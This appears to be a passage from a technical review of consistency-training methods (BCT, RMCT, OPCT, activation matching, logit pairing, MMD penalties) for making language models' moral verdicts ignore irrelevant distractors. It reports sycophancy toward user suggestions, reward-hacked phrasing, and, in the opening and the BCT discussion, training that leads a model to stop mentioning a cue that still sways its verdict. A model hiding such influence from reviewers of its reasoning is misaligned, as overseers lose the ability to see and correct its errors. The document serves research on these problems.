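Suppose a company has staff read a model's reasoning before anyone acts on its verdicts. If a response condemns the colleague and remarks that the stench of the bins outside the office suits his character, staff can see the error and discard the verdict. After BCT, the model might still judge him more harshly because of the bins but write only about the junior's lost credit. That is a good reason to condemn him, so staff would find nothing to object to. BCT also penalises the model for writing that the bins are irrelevant to the case, even though the company would want to see that reasoning.

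Part of the drop in mentions could be a statistical effect. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that a model sometimes switches answers by chance, in which case there is no effect of the cue to mention. When training removes switches caused by the cue, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, so the share of mentions falls even if the model is as likely as before to mention a cue that changed its answer. This can't explain the whole result, because on gpt-oss-20b, BCT didn't reduce the average number of switches on the five other cues, yet mentions still fell. Fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause either, because models trained the same way on clean prompts alone kept mentioning cues about as often as before.

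Chua and colleagues had seen little sign of this problem, mostly because GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned the cues even before BCT. They read 1,040 responses that followed a cue. For most kinds of cue, no response mentioned it. When the cue was the user's suggestion, 4% of responses mentioned it before BCT and 0% after.

RMCT may change the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Imran and colleagues cite evidence that rewards for final answers can change the reasoning that leads to them. If nearly every response that mentions the bins also answers "wrong", training the model to answer "wrong" less often will also make it mention the bins less often.

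### Correcting the answers the model actually writes

In BCT, the model learns from responses to the clean prompt, which may look nothing like what it would write with a cue in front of it. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) uses the responses that it does write. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. The student sees the wrapped prompt and writes a response. The teacher, which never changes, sees the clean prompt and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token of that response. For each token, the method computes

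δ = log p_student(token | wrapped prompt) − log p_teacher(token | clean prompt),

with both probabilities also taking into account the response so far. Training makes tokens with a positive δ less likely and tokens with a negative δ more likely.

If the verdict is a single token, δ is ln(0.92/0.80), or 0.140, when the student answers "wrong", and ln(0.08/0.20), or −0.916, when it answers "acceptable". The average, weighted by how often the student gives each answer, is 0.055 nats. This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(0.92 || 0.80), and it also reaches zero when the student's probability is 0.80. So OPCT, like RMCT, can leave the model uncertain about a dilemma.

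Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of factual questions, with and without a user who suggests a wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points the suggestion added to the share of responses that chose the suggested answer, on questions that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Before training | BCT-style fine-tuning | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
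| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The paper's summary emphasises a fall in the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, which understates the improvement because the rate counts every response that chose the suggested answer, including those that would have chosen it anyway. Subtracting one set of results from the other shows that the models picked that answer 5–6% of the time with no suggestion, so 8.1% is close to the lowest rate to expect. The increase over that 5–6% is a better measure, and OPCT removed about three quarters of it.

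The comparison with BCT isn't quite even. The BCT-style training used one response per question, generated at temperature 0 and reused for each suggestion, while OPCT used four fresh responses to each wrapped prompt. The extra variety may account for some of the gap, but it also made training slower. Training the three models took about 48 hours with OPCT, while six BCT-style runs took about two and a half hours.

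OPCT did much less damage to other abilities than the simpler method. After training against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions fell by 15–35 points with the simpler method and by no more than about 7 with OPCT. But the word "minimal" in the paper's title is too strong, because when Han and colleagues used OPCT to stop Qwen3-8B from being tricked into harmful answers, its score on the mathematics test fell from 80.8% to 59.2%.

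There are two reasons for caution before using OPCT on moral cases. First, the suggestions in the training data were always wrong, so a model could learn to discount users' suggestions in general. The tests couldn't reveal this because their suggestions were always wrong too. Gupta and colleagues did test correct cues on BCT, RMCT and two other methods, and found that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Second, OPCT probably discourages the model from mentioning the bins in its reasoning, much as BCT does, because a teacher that hasn't been shown the bins assigns a low probability to any sentence about them. Han and colleagues didn't measure this, although in one of their examples gpt-oss-20b noted after training that the user wanted an argument for option D, and rejected D as wrong.

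The teacher's prompt can also include information or instructions that the student's prompt lacks. In another experiment, the teacher received a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student learned to raise the danger without being told. When a distractor is too closely tied to a story to remove, a developer could tell the teacher to ignore irrelevant circumstances and train the student to respond as if it had received the same instruction. That would work only for models that follow the instruction, which Llama didn't do in Shaw and colleagues' tests.

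### Political balance

The experiments described so far used questions with correct answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, studied questions about values. They wanted a model to treat comparable subjects from the political left and right alike. For example, a model that criticises Christianity at length on request shouldn't refuse to criticise Islam.

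This method only loosely resembles the others, because its target isn't the model's own answer to a clean prompt. For each of about 500 topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Qwen3-14B, the model in training, answered the prompt "Tell me about [topic]", and Gemini rated its answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A rating at the midpoint earned 4 points, a slight slant earned 2, and a strong slant earned 1.

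An evasive answer is perfectly balanced, so this reward alone would encourage the model to give the same evasive answer to every political question. Phan and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a broken one. A balanced, substantive answer then earns 12 points, a slightly slanted but substantive one 6, and a balanced but evasive one 4. In the same training run, the model also answered another 500 prompts about how good or bad something was, and earned points for direct and thoughtful replies.

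A different model, GPT-5.5, scored the results on 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tone and framing across a pair | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness across both sides | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness, on a separate public test | 82% | 98% |

Prompting did not achieve the same result as training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, its tone score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

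Training also changed choices it had not targeted. The researchers asked Qwen to choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, then calculated how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one life in another. Before training, the value it placed on the lives of other racial groups typically differed from the value it placed on white people's lives by a factor of about 38. After training, the factor was about 3. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing moral judgment, and training improved the result, although a factor of 3 is still appalling.

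However, the political pairs are not counterfactual pairs. The war on drugs and drug decriminalisation, for example, differ in their effects as well as their politics, so an accurate description of one may need to be more critical than an accurate description of the other. A model that learns to use the same tone for both may be ignoring a relevant difference. The midpoint also depends on how extreme Gemini made the two slanted answers, and Phan and colleagues concede that the trained model will inherit any imbalance between them. Training moved Qwen's own policy preferences towards the centre as well. Some people will welcome that change, but a method for ignoring irrelevant context is supposed to leave the model's views alone.

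### Moral verdicts

Nobody seems to have used BCT, RMCT or OPCT on moral cases with and without distractors. The nearest result comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who trained a model with a reward for good arguments that didn't directly target consistency. On difficult dilemmas held out of training, the share of verdicts that flipped when the options were swapped fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when the model was given everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it sided with both narrators 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after.

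Four well-chosen worked examples in the prompt did better, without any training. Flips fell to 2.1% and siding with both narrators fell to 26.8%. A developer could give those examples to the teacher in OPCT and train the student to match the teacher's answers without seeing them. She would have to check what else the student learned, because with the examples in its prompt, the model accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%.

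## Adding a penalty for variation

Ordinary training never compares the model's answers to two versions of a case. A developer can add the comparison to the loss:

L = task loss + λ × variation.

The task loss is the one she would have used without the penalty, such as cross-entropy on the raters' verdicts. The second term, the invariance penalty, grows when the model's outputs or internal states vary with the nuisance feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

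In the running example, the model affected by the bins and the steady model have the same loss, 0.306, under ordinary training on the label "wrong". Suppose the developer measures variation as the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, between the two prompts. The affected model's log-odds of "wrong" are 1.386 on the clean prompt and 2.442 with the bins, a difference of 1.056. With λ at 0.1, its loss rises to 0.412 while the steady model's stays at 0.306, so even a small penalty gives the steady model the lower loss.

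### From no penalty to a very large one

The penalty must be stronger to remove the variation when the nuisance feature predicts the label. In the unbalanced dataset described earlier, 80% of the cases with unpleasant text were labelled "wrong", compared with 20% of the cases without it. Suppose the facts of these cases are evenly balanced, so the model can use only the background to predict the label. Minimising the loss then gives "wrong" a probability of 0.80 − 2λ with the unpleasant text and 0.20 + 2λ without it, until the two probabilities meet at 0.50 as λ increases.

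| λ | P("wrong"), unpleasant text | P("wrong"), no such text | Task loss on the training data | Task loss where the text predicts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.916 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.526 | 0.780 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.592 | 0.714 |
| 0.15 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The penalty lowers accuracy on the training data, where unpleasant text tends to go with the label "wrong", but improves it on new data where that correlation is gone. A developer who chose λ by testing on more cases from the same source would therefore set it to zero. The developer instead needs a test set in which each distractor appears equally often with each label.

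In this example, raising λ above 0.15 changes nothing, because no variation is left to remove. The same is true in principle of any penalty on well-chosen pairs, because the task loss still favours the most accurate of the steady models however large λ gets. But a very large λ is risky in practice, because a model that always gives the same answer also has no variation, and training can easily produce one. When Veitch and colleagues set the penalty too high in one experiment, their classifier gave every input the same label.

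A penalty on the absolute difference, as in the table, can remove an effect completely. Squaring the difference makes the penalty very small for small effects, so if the feature helps to predict the label, a little of its influence remains at any finite λ.

### Pairing the log-odds

This kind of penalty entered text classification through research on fairness. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a model that scored internet comments for toxicity. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their remedy, counterfactual logit pairing, minimises

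Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the ordinary loss, g is the log-odds of "toxic" (the logit), and x′ is a copy of the comment x with different identity terms. The two sentences about people are 7.8 apart on the log-odds scale, so they would add 7.8λ to the loss.

Garg and colleagues compared logit pairing with augmentation and with a method they call blindness, which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. They report that blindness and logit pairing addressed the problem without harming the classifier's performance, but they don't make the same claim for augmentation. Blindness guarantees invariance to the listed terms, but it can't handle a pair such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where more than one word changes. It would be even less useful when the irrelevant context is a whole paragraph, such as one about a drunk at a station.

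They also had to decide which pairs deserve the same answer. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" generally isn't, so a classifier should be able to treat them differently. In one version of the method, they applied the penalty only to comments that people had labelled non-toxic, because changing the group named in a toxic comment is more likely to change whether it is toxic. A similar rule might help with moral cases. If raters find an act acceptable despite a bad smell, removing the smell will rarely make the act wrong, but adding a smell to an acceptable act can, as with the rubbish under the neighbour's window.

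If the smell of the bins shifts the log-odds by 1.056 in every case, the KL divergence penalizes the shift mostly in borderline cases, while logit pairing penalizes it equally in all cases, including obvious ones where a smell can't realistically flip the verdict. Logit pairing also has no reference answer, so the model's outputs for the two versions of a case can match at any value. Only the labels in the task loss keep the model from giving the same output for every case.

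If the model is simple enough, the developer can penalise the nuisance feature directly. In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) used classifiers that give each word its own weight. An ordinary classifier of film reviews gave "Spielberg" more weight than "interesting" (0.874 against 0.576). Penalising irrelevant words heavily and relevant words lightly changed these weights to 0.290 and 0.712. A large language model has no single weight for a word like "bins". The word's effect is spread over many layers of calculation, so later methods compare the results of those calculations.

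### Matching internal states

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these running lists the residual stream. In activation consistency training (ACT), Irpan and colleagues train the model so that its lists for the wrapped prompt resemble the original model's lists for the clean one. The loss is the average, over layers l and shared tokens t, of

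‖h(t, l, wrapped) − h₀(t, l, clean)‖²,

where h is the list in the model being trained and h₀ is the list in the model before training. The double bars with the square mean: subtract the lists entry by entry, square the differences and add them up.

Because h₀ never changes, a model that gave every prompt the same answer would have a high loss. A very large λ pulls the model towards its original treatment of the clean prompt, including any mistakes. Useful weights for this penalty are very small. Irpan and colleagues used 0.0001, as did Africa and Mani in their own version. Africa and Mani explain that the numbers in these lists can exceed 100, so their squared differences are very large.

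When Irpan and colleagues tried to match the states at every token position, the model stopped behaving as intended, so they matched only the longest ending that the two prompts share. That ending includes the whole case and the question if the sentence about the bins comes first, but only the question and the prompt's closing formatting if the sentence comes after the case.

For a one-word verdict, matching the last token alone would be enough in principle. The model calculates the probabilities of its first word from the last layer's list at that position, so an exact match there would reproduce the clean verdict. In a longer answer, later words can still draw directly on the sentence about the bins.

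Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching internal states would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, factual multiple-choice questions in which the prompt suggested a wrong answer. As the model read each prompt, they overwrote its internal states, at every layer and every token, with those recorded on the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting the states at a single middle layer gave only 65%.

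The model answered 61% of the clean questions correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time by chance, so it would score about 87% even if the suggestion had no influence. The overwriting reached 86%, so it removed nearly all of the suggestion's influence. Training with ACT brought the same model to only 64%. Part of the difference may be because the overwriting covered the entire prompt, while the training covered only the shared ending.

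The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer before training, after ACT, and after BCT, which trains on the model's written answers to clean prompts.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

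ACT neither failed nor far outperformed BCT, although Irpan and colleagues had expected one or the other. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, ACT barely helped, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT is also easier to run because it doesn't need access to the model's internal states.

The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the internal states for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart even as the answers became more alike. ACT kept the states close but hardly reduced the BCT loss.

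ACT may have an advantage over BCT for moral cases. It never trains on a written response, so unlike BCT, it doesn't directly discourage the model from mentioning the bins in its reasoning. ACT might still have that effect, because states that match those from the clean prompt contain little about the bins. Irpan and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Matching what happens inside each layer

In each layer of these models, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block called the MLP processes each token's information separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) built one penalty for attention and one for the MLP. The attention penalty compares the attention patterns at the tokens that the clean and wrapped prompts share, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The MLP penalty compares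 the directions of the lists of numbers inside the MLP. With both penalties, training changes only the attention weights, so the model can make its MLP states match only by changing what information reaches them.

They trained five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on prompts with suggested answers, then tested them in two ways. The first test measured how much, in percentage points, suggesting an answer to a factual question increased how often the model chose it. The second used survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, and measured how often the model gave the answer that fitted the user's views, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. These are the averages over the five models.

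| Training | Effect of a suggestion, factual questions | Agreement with the user, survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 points | 90.3% |
| BCT | 32.3 points | 79.3% |
| ACT | 0.4 points | 79.7% |
| Attention matching | 2.7 points | 83.9% |
| MLP matching | 3.5 points | 83.8% |

Matching internal states almost eliminated the effect on factual questions, but on the survey questions, which are closer to moral judgment, the models still agreed with the user about 80% of the time or more. The survey questions differ from the training prompts in both topic and format, so it's hard to know which difference was responsible. A developer who wants more stable moral verdicts should expect results closer to those on the survey questions than to those on the factual ones. BCT appeared to work on the survey questions only because one model's agreement fell from 92% to 46%. In the other four models,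 agreement fell only from 90% to 88%.

The weak result for BCT on factual questions conflicts with an earlier one. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT raised Gemma 3 4B's avoidance of suggested answers by 12 points, while Gautam and colleagues found no effect on the same model. Irpan and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method separately. Gautam and colleagues used the same 4,000 prompts, a single pass through them and the same small set of adjustable weights for all four methods, which may have suited BCT badly. It is too early to conclude that matching internal states is generally better.

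To preserve the model's general abilities, they also tried mixing in training that kept it close to the original on ordinary prompts, but found that too much of this training could weaken the benefit. With attention matching on Gemma 3 4B, the suggestion's effect fell by 97% with a small amount of it and by only 56% with a large amount. They had added this training because the model was becoming incoherent, but later traced the incoherence to an unrelated bug.

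Training against one problem sometimes affected another. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT on attempts to trick it into harmful answers cut its sycophancy to 42% of the original level. But it didn't make the model any harder to trick on the test used, so the model may not have learned a general habit of ignoring misleading text. MLP matching on sycophancy made the model more resistant to a different attack, but made its responses less even-tempered when a user kept rejecting its work.

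Gautam and colleagues suggest that matching internal states works best when the clean and wrapped prompts share most of their text and differ by a short addition. An anecdote before a moral case meets this condition, but a long conversation in which the user grows steadily angrier doesn't, because much of the wrapped prompt has no clean counterpart to match.

### Verdicts with explanations

Suppose the model judges the colleague in three paragraphs instead of one word. The developer wants the same judgment with and without the bins, but she doesn't need the same sentences. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, faced this problem with race and gender in open-ended requests, such as for cooking instructions. They sorted their 2,582 pairs by whether the two responses should be the same, should differ, or could do either. In their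 main experiments, they applied the penalties only to pairs that should get the same response.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B's responses more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. This was partly because the reward model, a second model that scores responses, had biases of its own. It usually gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white person (69% of comparisons) or a man (74%).

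One of their penalties compares the average rewards for the two versions of a request:

½(μ − μ′)²,

where μ and μ′ are the averages. The weakness of this penalty is that scores given under different prompts don't share a scale, so a gap may reflect the prompt and not the responses. Their best method swaps the demographic words in the responses and compares both sets of responses under the same prompt.

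Another method, making the next-word probabilities match, worked well on tests that force a choice between fixed answers, but much worse on open-ended responses. The two responses started out alike and then diverged, with remarks about race or gender added. A developer who checked only whether the model answered "wrong" or "acceptable" could miss a similar change in the explanation.

For the best method, they tried penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The largest weight gave the smallest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, but it lowered reward on other prompts, accuracy on one fairness test and the quality of open-ended responses. They settled on 0.1. No method brought the model back to the level of invariance it had before reinforcement learning.

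To keep moral verdicts consistent, the developer would need a separate penalty for changes in the verdict itself. A well-written condemnation of the colleague might earn the same score as a well-written defence of him, so the average rewards could match even if every verdict flipped.

### When there are no pairs

Sometimes the developer can't write the second version. She may have thousands of forum posts, each labeled angry or calm, but no reliable way to make an angry post calm without changing the story. Veitch and colleagues worked out what she can still require of the model when she has only the posts, the verdicts and a label for the nuisance feature.

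Let Z be the nuisance feature, Y the verdict in the data and f the model's output. The condition f ⊥ Z (f is independent of Z) means that outputs have the same distribution for angry and calm posts. The condition f ⊥ Z | Y means that the same is true among posts with the same verdict. Veitch and colleagues proved that a counterfactually invariant model satisfies one or the other, depending on how the data arose.

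| What causes what | Why the feature and the label go together | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful | A common cause affects both | f ⊥ Z |
| The text causes the label | Someone selected the data in a way that depends on both | f ⊥ Z given Y |
| The label causes the text, as when a critic's star rating shapes the review | Either reason | f ⊥ Z given Y |

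The second row also requires the assumption that the link between feature and label is purely spurious. This means that, once the feature is known, the part of the text that the feature doesn't affect contains everything else that helps to predict the label.

These conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose anger raises the probability of "wrong" from 0.2 to 0.8 in disputes about money and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 in disputes about promises. If each kind of dispute makes up half of the angry posts and half of the calm posts, both groups contain the same mixture of 0.2s and 0.8s. The output is then independent of anger, although changing the tone of any single post would flip its verdict. Opposite effects can also cancel in the mean shift, which makes it an incomplete measure. When important variables are missing from the data, the feature can also affect the output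 even though the two look independent.

To turn a condition into a penalty, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It needs a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for very different ones. For groups A and B,

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B.

If the two groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel. Comparing averages would be simpler but would miss other differences between the distributions. If every calm post gets 0.5 and the angry ones split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the averages are equal but the MMD is well above zero. For f ⊥ Z, the penalty is the MMD between angry and calm posts. For f ⊥ Z | Y, the developer calculates this MMD separately for posts labelled "wrong" and posts labelled "acceptable", then adds the two results.

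Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties at many values of λ on BERT, an early language model. In one experiment, they altered common words in product reviews, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxxx", so that the spelling partly predicted the rating. Here the label causes the text, so the matching penalty is the one calculated within each label. It cut the share of predictions that flipped with the spelling to 1.4%, with little loss of accuracy. The mismatched penalty reduced that share to 2.8% at best and made the model much less accurate. In another experiment on reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the nuisance feature than it was with no penalty.

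### Which condition fits moral verdicts

Annotators read a case and then choose a verdict, so the text causes the label. If a common cause links the nuisance feature Z to the verdict, the right condition is that the model's output f is unconditionally independent of Z, written f ⊥ Z. Suppose posts from one forum mention smells more often and go to a stricter team of annotators, but the acts are equally serious on every forum. A model that ignores smells should then give the same spread of verdicts with and without them. Requiring independence within each label would be a mistake, because the stricter team also condemns milder acts. Among the cases labelled "wrong", those that mention smells are therefore milder on average, and a good model should be less sure that they are wrong.

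The answer changes if the writer knew the label before writing the case. When a developer asks a writer for an example of a wrong act, the label shapes the text, so the developer should require independence within each label. The same applies to a dataset filtered by both verdict and tone, as long as the link between verdict and tone is purely spurious.

Plain independence also requires the acts to be equally serious in the two groups, and in real cases they often aren't. Suppose 100 cases contain unpleasant details and 80 of those acts are wrong, while another 100 contain none and 20 are wrong. A model that judges every act correctly and ignores the unpleasant details answers "wrong" 80% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. The model is invariant, but the penalty for f ⊥ Z would still penalize this difference.

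To satisfy that penalty, the model has to label the same share of acts wrong in both groups, which removes a legitimate difference between them. If the share is 50%, the model must label 30 wrong acts in the first group acceptable and 30 acceptable acts in the second group wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. No other share gives higher accuracy.

Requiring independence only within each label doesn't penalize this model, since it calls every wrong act wrong and every acceptable act acceptable in both groups. But this requirement can also penalize a good model. If the wrong acts with unpleasant details are mostly assaults and those without are mostly petty thefts, a good model will be surer about the assaults, and the penalty will push it to be equally sure about both. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when a common cause links the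 nuisance feature to the relevant parts of the text.

Adding the distractors at random avoids the difficulty, because unpleasant details are then unrelated to how serious the act is, and an invariant model satisfies both conditions. But a developer who can add a distractor also has the case without it, so she might as well use a penalty on pairs, which compares the two verdicts for each case. The MMD is most useful for features that nobody can cleanly edit, such as the angry tone of a long post.

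### Invariance across sources

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, has the developer sort her data by source, for example into forum posts, workplace complaints and textbook cases. She needs neither pairs nor labels for the nuisance feature. The method trains the model to represent each case so that the same final rule predicts the verdict best in every source. If mentions of smells are correlated with "wrong" verdicts in the forum posts but not in the textbook cases, a rule that relies on smells can't be the best in both. In the practical version, the penalty for each source is larger the more that scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss on that source.

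In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that even in a simple linear setting, the method may rely on irrelevant features unless there are more sources than such features. Moral cases contain dozens of irrelevant features, and a developer rarely has as many as five sources. They also found that with more complex models, the method can fail badly on data that differ much from the training data, which is where the developer needs it to work.

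Veitch and colleagues add that this line of work tries to predict a label from its causes, so it doesn't cover data in which the label shapes the text. It also can't remove a fault that all the sources share. If people on the forum, in the office and in the textbook all describe wrongdoers as smelly, the link between smells and "wrong" will remain because it doesn't vary between sources.

### Distribution penalties in large language models

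In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of the MMD on a large language model, using Llama-3 8B and applying the penalty to the reward model. They built question-and-answer data in which "Yes, you are right." opened the better response in 80% of examples and the worse response in the other 20%. They then trained reward models with and without the penalty, and used each one to train a chatbot.

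With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled responses on 92.67% of the test prompts. This fell to 62.64% with the penalty for plain independence and to 19.78% when Wang and colleagues applied the penalty separately to the better and worse responses. The ranking makes sense because the data have the same 80–20 split as the example with unpleasant details. Responses with the phrase were better on average, and plain independence would have prevented the reward model from scoring them higher.

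The experiment's results are weaker evidence about sycophancy than they appear. In the prompt template, the user's guess is always correct, so the reply "Yes, you are right" was true. The training removed a verbal habit, and nobody checked whether the chatbot would contradict a user who was wrong.

In another of their tests, which is closer to moral judgment, the model makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The test measures how much those decisions depend on age, race and gender. This time the penalty for plain independence did better, with an average dependence score of 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the penalty applied separately and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model.

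The penalties can also greatly reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues selected reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic. On film reviews, applying the penalty separately lowered average accuracy from 74% to 59%, not far above guessing, while the penalty for plain independence raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, applying the penalty separately raised accuracy from between 59% and 79% to at least 97%. The two sets have the same causal structure, so the theory gives no reason for them to need different penalties. A developer who uses the MMD on moral cases will have to try both versions and check the accuracy of each.

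## Testing on distractors that training did not include

After training with one of these methods, a model may stop changing its moral judgments when a prompt mentions a smelly bin. It may have learned to ignore irrelevant surroundings in general, or only to ignore bins. Users will also mention barking dogs, bad sandwiches and delayed trains, so the developer has to test the model on distractors that the training data did not include.

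### How new the test is

A test can differ from the training data in several ways. The examples below assume that the training distractors were sentences about smelly bins, always placed before the case.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The case | The same sentence about the bins, before a case about a broken promise |
| The wording | "The whole office stank of rubbish that morning" |
| The position | The sentence about the bins comes after the case |
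| The distractor family | A pneumatic drill outside the office |
| The kind of irrelevance | The answer options in the opposite order, or a bystander who sees nothing wrong |
| The model | The original test, after someone has fine-tuned the model to write marketing emails |

A drill is similar to the bins because both make the surroundings unpleasant, but the order of the options is similar only in that it shouldn't affect the judgment. A model that learned to ignore option order from training on bins would have learned something much more general than ignoring unpleasant surroundings.

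Researchers use "held-out" for more than one of these rows, which can make compatible results look contradictory. Gautam and colleagues reported that ACT, the method that matches internal states, almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer on held-out prompts. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the effect of held-out cues remained after ACT. After checking the evaluation code, they explained that the earlier test used new questions with cue wordings from training, while theirs used new types of cue.

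### Leaving out one family at a time

A developer can use a leave-one-family-out design to test whether training carries over to new distractor families. She sorts her distractors into families, trains a model on all but one family, and tests it on the one she left out. She then repeats this, leaving out a different family each time.

The texts that Shaw and colleagues collected are a good starting point, but only ten of them are unpleasant. Those ten are split among three families (smells, noises and mishaps), so each family has only three or four texts, few enough for a model to memorise. A researcher might write 30 for each family instead.

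With six families, she needs eight training runs: six that each leave out one family, one that includes all six, and a control trained on the model's own answers to clean prompts. Every run should use the same number of examples; otherwise the model trained on all six families would also have seen more data. She tests every model on the same cases, none of which appeared in training. Using three random seeds for each run makes 24 runs in total, which is feasible for small models. Gupta and colleagues trained and tested more than 50 versions of two small models in about 210 hours on single graphics processors.

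The flip rates in this table are made up. Rerunning the clean prompts flips 2% of verdicts in this example.

| Family tested | Before training | Control | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foul smells | 14% | 13% | 5% | 3% |
| Loud noises | 10% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Annoying mishaps | 16% | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Pleasant anecdotes | 9% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| Option order | 18% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
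| User's opinion | 22% | 19% | 18% | 4% |

Training on all the distractors, including smells, lowers the flip rate for smells by 10 points compared with the control. Training on all of them except smells lowers it by 8 points, so 80% of the benefit carries over. For the user's opinion, the reduction is 15 points when training includes it and 1 point when it doesn't, so only about 7% carries over. This model has learned to ignore anecdotes, and it can also learn to ignore opinions and option order, but only if training includes them.

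Transfer to a distractor family left out of training is good for four of the six families and almost absent for the other two. The average flip rates across all six, 13.5% for the control and 9.0% for a family left out of training, hide this difference and look like modest transfer everywhere.

The good results may also overstate how well the model ignores unfamiliar distractors. When the developer leaves out smells, the model still trains on noises and mishaps, which are similar. To learn whether it can ignore anecdotes without having trained on any, she should leave out all four anecdote families at once. She should also define the families before she sees any results, since it is easy to define them afterwards in a way that makes transfer look better.

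Small differences in how often distractors change a model's judgments could be due to chance. With 400 test cases, the gap between 5% and 3% is about one and a half standard errors, while the gap between 16% and 5% is about five. A model that judged every action "wrong" would score 0% on every distractor, so interpreting these rates also requires a separate test of whether the model's judgments respond to morally relevant facts.

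Nobody seems to have published such a table for moral distractors. The best evidence on how training carries over comes from factual questions.

### Four methods, one trained cue

Gupta and colleagues trained two small, older models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same questions using BCT (which reuses the model's clean answers), ACT and attention matching (which match the model's internal activity), and RMCT (which matches how often the model gives a given answer).

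The training data contained 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggested answer. The test used 465 other questions with the same type of cue and five new types, such as an answer planted earlier in the conversation or an argument for a wrong option. Imran and colleagues had also used all of these types. The table shows how often a cue for a wrong option made a model choose that option, counting only questions the model answered correctly without the cue.

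| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Attention matching | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods reduced the trained cue's effect on both models. They also reduced the average effect of the new cues, though by less, except for BCT on Llama. On Gemma, ACT removed about half of the trained cue's effect and an eighth of the new cues' effect.

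On Llama, BCT had little average effect on how often the model followed new cues, because two opposite changes offset each other. The model followed planted answers less often (58.0%, down from 75.1%) and arguments for a wrong option more often (74.3%, up from 50.9%). A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the training was harmless. Imran and colleagues, who trained on arguments instead, also found that BCT's transfer to new cues depended on the model and the cue.

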